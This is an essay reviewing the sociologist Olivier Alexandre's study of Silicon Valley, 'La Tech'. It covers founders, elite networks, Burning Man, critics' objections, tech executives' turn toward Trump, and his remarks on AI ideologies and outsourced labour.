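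The slides that Alexandre showed in Avignon map the system. They show more than 30,000 entrepreneurs and 12,000 start-ups, along with the investors, who put 40% of American venture capital into the region, and the lawyers, the best of whom charge $600 an hour. The system also includes universities, city halls, a specialised press and about 40 international conferences a year. More than 39,000 contractors and gig workers serve technology companies in two counties alone. Founders need most of these people but control few of them, so a founder's biography can explain only a small part of a company's success.

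Alexandre's typical worker in this system is the "player". Deubel, a retired school inspector, explains in a detailed summary, *Note de lecture : La tech*, that players want to reorganise the world through technology and that the game is not a pastime for them. The player is an ideal type, a simplified figure for comparison with real people, so no interviewee has to fit it exactly.

Players constantly try to improve their position. They follow the centre of activity, which spread from Santa Clara County to Palo Alto and then to San Francisco. They make more acquaintances than friends, partly because people leave so often and partly because acquaintances bring more news of opportunities, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter found. Companies change just as constantly, which Alexandre calls the "Proteus syndrome", after the Greek god who kept changing shape. Teams change tasks, offices, names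 and bosses, and hire people and then lay them off, because company leaders think change is both inevitable and desirable.

The players' stated values differ from the usual ones of capitalism. In his slides, Alexandre contrasts a "normal" capitalism of corporations, commodities, property and profits with a digital one of commons, free access, open source and promises. This contrast describes what people in the industry admire better than it describes how their employers make money. According to Deubel, Google, Apple and Facebook had combined revenue of 497.5 billion dollars in 2021 and kept 15% of it as net profit.

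The chapter on developers shows how the system works from day to day. In extracts translated by the blog Startup-Book, Alexandre starts with the historian Alfred Chandler, who described how managers at the top of big 19th-century American companies gathered information and sent orders down. This arrangement doesn't suit software, because nobody knows at the start how long a program will take to write or exactly what it will do. Alexandre then turns to Fred Brooks, who recommended small teams built around one central programmer, like a surgical team around its chief surgeon. The manager's job in this arrangement is to keep the team coherent.

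Many of these developers leave good jobs to found companies, giving up a high salary, bonuses, health insurance and free meals for more work and a small chance of success. This is puzzling in a profession so attached to reason. Alexandre argues that they want to control the value their work may create. Founding a company is a poor way to become comfortably rich, but it has the greatest potential reward.

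### Nine failures for each success

Alexandre says that nine in ten start-ups fail, and he applies the same rate to projects inside large companies. The figure is a rule of thumb and depends on what counts as success, which for investors means the sale of the company or its listing on the stock market. These odds are easier to accept for an investor who backs many companies than for a founder, who usually has only one at a time.

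Storytelling makes the odds easier to accept and helps sell a project. Serman's guide to local manners recommends both data and stories. Serman writes that nothing is clearer or more objective than data, but that a story is "a missile with a precise target". A new company has little data, so it has to rely heavily on its story to persuade people.

Alexandre also says that technology workers accept failure because they learn from it. For them, success means making something work, whether code, a company or even their own body, and money is only part of it. This is plausible, but the evidence is hard to interpret, because anyone would want to say they had learned a lot from a failure.

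### Burning Man

He devotes a chapter to the desert festival Burning Man. It began in 1986 as a gathering of about 20 people on a San Francisco beach and now draws up to 80,000. Participants live for a week in a temporary city where temperatures can range from below zero at night to over 40°C in the day. The organisers burn a giant wooden figure at the end of the festival.

Alexandre thinks the festival restores some of the magic that its participants take out of the world during the rest of the year, when they build tools that measure and calculate. In the desert they face a series of tests that unsettle their habits and sense of who they are, and they take what they learn back to their projects. The festival also serves as a substitute family for people who live far from their own. In 2008, 67% of participants were in touch with other participants outside the festival.

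People also do business at the festival. Deubel mentions that people in the lines of vehicles going in and out talk about fundraising, takeovers and poaching staff. Abélès sees no real break between the logic of Silicon Valley and the euphoria of the festival, since people use it to extend their networks and present their projects. This fits Alexandre's argument well, because participants can sincerely believe in giving things away and still make business contacts.

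It is less clear how many people the festival affects. Alexandre told CNRS News that a quarter of the participants come from Silicon Valley, which would be about 20,000 people. His slides list 300,000 direct technology jobs in the region. Even if all 20,000 worked in technology, more than nine in ten of the region's technology workers would not attend in any given year and would have to renew their belief in some other way, if at all.

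### Who gets to the top

Alexandre told CNRS News that Silicon Valley works like an aristocracy, although it presents itself as a meritocracy. He said it is built around Stanford and a group of about 3,000 people, including company directors, leading investors and star engineers, who monopolise the leading roles.

In his slides, Alexandre separates 25,000 ordinary entrepreneurs from "superentrepreneurs", the most successful 4%. Women are 19% of the founders and apparently only 5.3% of the top group. University dropouts, whom the industry celebrates, make up just 4.16% of the superentrepreneurs. Founders most often attended Stanford, Berkeley, Harvard or MIT, and many have parents in the higher intellectual professions. Their average age is around 45, but the most successful are much closer to the stereotype of the young founder.

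"Aristocracy" is still partly a figure of speech. Half the region's people come from abroad, and some founders who become very rich do not come from long-wealthy families. The figures show that the top group is narrower than the pool it comes from, but not why. Investors may favour Stanford graduates for their connections or, as a defender of the meritocracy would argue, because those graduates start better companies. To find out which, Alexandre would need to compare founders who had similar companies but different backgrounds.

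According to Deubel's summary, the median income of the region's richest tenth of households rose by 87% between 2010 and 2020. Alexandre quotes a 2016 interview with Brian Basinger, who ran a local organisation and did not think technology workers meant any harm. Basinger compared their focus on their work to being at war, and said they weren't against the right to housing but were too absorbed to think about it.

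### What reviewers objected to

Boboc reviewed Alexandre's *La Tech* in 2024 for *La Nouvelle Revue du Travail*, a French journal on work. Abélès's review, from May 2023, discusses the book's limits more sharply. He criticizes the book for not comparing Silicon Valley with other technology regions and for relying on the players' own categories, and he has two further complaints about the end of the book.

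Abélès wanted more on transhumanism, the movement that hopes to improve human beings fundamentally through technology. Alexandre treats it as one of several local creeds. The diagram he uses to relate them goes back to a 2013 post on the writer Julia Galef's blog, a slight basis for so large a subject. By 2025 his slides had a fuller map of ideas from the 1940s onwards, including hackers, effective altruism, accelerationism and the "dark enlightenment", an anti-democratic current. The map shows that these ideas coexist, but not what people do because they believe them, which was Abélès's question.

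The same slides partly supply the missing comparison. They describe the "industrial district", a place where many firms in related trades share knowledge, workers and investors, with Birmingham in 1920 as an example. Alexandre can use this concept to compare regions.

Abélès also objects to Alexandre's proposal that political leaders supervise venture capital. Deubel reports that Alexandre would steer companies' investments towards sustainable development. Abélès finds the case thin, because the rest of the book suggests that Silicon Valley will resist state control for a long time. Events since 2023 support Abélès. President Biden proposed social and environmental standards for venture capital, and Alexandre lists that proposal among the reasons some investors turned to Donald Trump.

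### Why some technology leaders backed Trump

The book describes a region of mostly Democratic voters. In the early 2010s, 2,600 of San Francisco's 468,000 registered voters were registered with the Libertarian Party. Two years after the book appeared, Alexandre had to explain why some of the best-known people in the industry had supported a Republican. He answers most fully in the Le Monde interview *Pour la Silicon Valley, «Trump est vu comme une opportunité»* (2025).

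He divides the supporters into layers. Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and David Sacks are closest to Trump. Others, such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, present themselves as patriots. He sees Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jeff Bezos of Amazon as opportunists making the best of the situation.

Alexandre gives most weight to the difficult period the industry had entered. Interest rates had risen, AI required enormous investments, China was competing and governments on both sides of the Atlantic wanted to regulate. Relations with the Democrats had also worsened. Biden did not invite Tesla to a 2021 summit on electric cars, which Musk resented, and appointed Lina Khan to pursue competition cases. Investors disliked Biden's plans to tax unrealised gains and to impose strict rules on cryptocurrencies. Alexandre thinks many of them backed Trump mainly to stop Kamala Harris.

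Alexandre treats ideology as secondary in this account but does not dismiss it. He describes a small and influential line of reactionary conservatives that goes back to the origins of Stanford. They believe that affirmative action leads to mediocrity and that society should favour the best minds, whom they often take to be white male engineers. Libertarians in the region are more varied, but tend to see the company as the basic political unit and want to limit the influence of states, unions and small shareholders. Alexandre told Delépine (2025), in the interview *Olivier Alexandre, sociologue au CNRS et spécialiste de l'industrie du numérique*, that Musk and the technology industry wanted to shrink the public sphere to benefit the private one.

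Alexandre insists that most of Silicon Valley did not turn to Trump. More technology billionaires supported Harris than Trump, and employees of Netflix, Google and Apple still gave overwhelmingly to Democrats. Trump's share of the vote rose from 9% in 2016 to 16% in 2024 in San Francisco, but did not exceed 25% in the three counties of Silicon Valley. His supporters were louder and spent more. Musk spent over $250 million, while Bill Gates reportedly gave Harris $50 million. Fortune (2024) reported the same split during the campaign, when messages of support for Harris appeared after Musk, Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump.

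These figures complicate his explanation. High interest rates and the cost of AI affected the whole industry, including the billionaires who preferred Harris, so neither can explain who changed sides. The proposed rules on venture capital and cryptocurrencies explain this better, because they threatened investors such as Andreessen and Sacks in particular.

His remark that a California AI bill was "withdrawn" is also wrong on a detail if he meant SB 1047, the best-known candidate. The legislature passed that bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Newsom is a Democrat, so in this case the party gave the bill's opponents in the industry what they wanted.

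Alexandre doubted that the coalition would last. It joined workers hurt by deindustrialisation, who wanted the borders closed, to an industry that depends on immigrants. The two sides had already clashed in late 2024, when Trump chose the Indian-born engineer Sriram Krishnan as an AI adviser. Alexandre thought Vice President J. D. Vance would be crucial, because he came from Ohio and Silicon Valley investors backed him.

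So far the alliance at the top between technology executives and the administration has proved stronger than Alexandre expected. In April, Albergotti (2025) described a widening gap between the two, but by July many of the executives were in Washington to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan (Goldman, 2025). Trump and Musk fell out for several months and then made up, with Vance as mediator, according to Jahier in *Décoder l'IA, reprendre le contrôle*. Alexandre was right about Vance's importance, although Vance used his influence to hold the alliance together.

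By spring 2026 the advocacy group Public Citizen, in *Big Tech Embraces Trump* (2026), was accusing companies of deliberate campaigns to win the administration's favour. Kohut, in *Tech oligarchs in the US*, describes the two sides as dependent on each other, which may explain why quarrels have not ended the relationship. Levy (2025), in *I Thought I Knew Silicon Valley I Was Wrong*, compared it to a suicide pact, and Journal du Net's *Big Tech* (2026) judged that the companies' opportunism had benefited them but also exposed them to considerable risk. None of these accounts tests Alexandre's other doubt, which was whether Trump's working-class voters would put up with the executives.

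### What he says about AI

Alexandre mostly treats AI as the latest product of the Silicon Valley system. He comments on the beliefs around it, the labour behind it and the power it gives to a few entrepreneurs.

Alexandre discussed two Silicon Valley beliefs with CNRS News, longtermism and the technological singularity. The singularity is the idea that machines will one day surpass human intelligence and transform the world in unpredictable ways. He describes longtermism as a school of thought about preserving human potential over hundreds of years or more, mainly through technological progress. Both ideas spread through online publications and through groups that bring together business, universities and foundations, which explains how they found money and followers in California. But philosophers at Oxford did much of the work on longtermism, and it also aims to prevent human extinction,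 so "Silicon Valley ideology" describes only part of it.

Alexandre discusses outsourced labour when describing how far Silicon Valley extends beyond California. He gives the example of Nairobi, which has become an outsourcing centre for companies including OpenAI. He also criticises companies for moving content moderation to countries with much lower social and environmental standards, and for calling their products "immaterial" when they depend on rare-earth mining and a polluting industry. He doesn't say how many workers are involved or what they are paid.

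His main objection is political, and it underlies his questions about Altman's and Musk's plans. In the interview with University of California Press, he said that treating Silicon Valley as the only model would give its entrepreneurs "a monopoly on our futures". He holds everyone else partly responsible, saying that "we agree" to this monopoly. He also thinks the industry gives people a false sense of abundance. Information is plentiful, but water, energy and healthy ecosystems are not, and in his view most people in Silicon Valley are too busy to pay attention to this scarcity.

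These interviews and his slides do not cover alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, or the possibility that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. This matters for his treatment of longtermism, because a sociologist can explain why fears about AI took hold in a certain group, but the group's social background does not determine whether those fears are justified. His map of ideas also puts effective altruists and accelerationists in the same landscape, though many effective altruists want to slow AI down and accelerationists want to speed it up.

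### Recent work

*Les ruses de la raison numérique* (Alexandre, 2026) reviews Sébastien Broca's history of how the internet went from utopia to dystopia. He and Broca had both been on the programme of a round table at the Centre Internet et Société's *Journées du CIS 2025* (2025), about why digital capitalism grew stronger despite the opposition to it. Broca works from about a thousand documents, including court rulings, articles and tweets. Alexandre admires the research but thinks the method makes the victory of the large companies look inevitable, because the documents all seem to lead to it when they are read one after another in hindsight. He adds that the law is less uniform than Broca suggests, since Californian courts have little in common with Texan ones.

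He objects above all to the term "big tech", because it suggests a uniform group that has long been in control and will remain so. He points to Kodak, Nokia, BlackBerry and Yahoo, which all fell. These examples are fair, but Deubel's summary of *La Tech* includes counterexamples. Around 2019, Google had 90% of the world's search market, and its Android system ran on 85% of mobile phones. Broca could also reply with Alexandre's own thesis that the system stays the same while the companies change. If so, Yahoo's fall did little to weaken the system. The "monopoly" Alexandre fears makes most sense as the dominance of one model of innovation, whichever entrepreneurs lead it.

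AOC also published articles by him in July 2024 and on two consecutive days in May 2025. Judging by the Avignon slides, he is now extending the study of Silicon Valley with more data and more collaborators, including Antoine Houssard, Fabien Tarissan and Céline Vaslin. The larger data set could show whether the advantages of a Stanford degree or a well-educated family persist among founders who raised similar amounts of money at the same stage.
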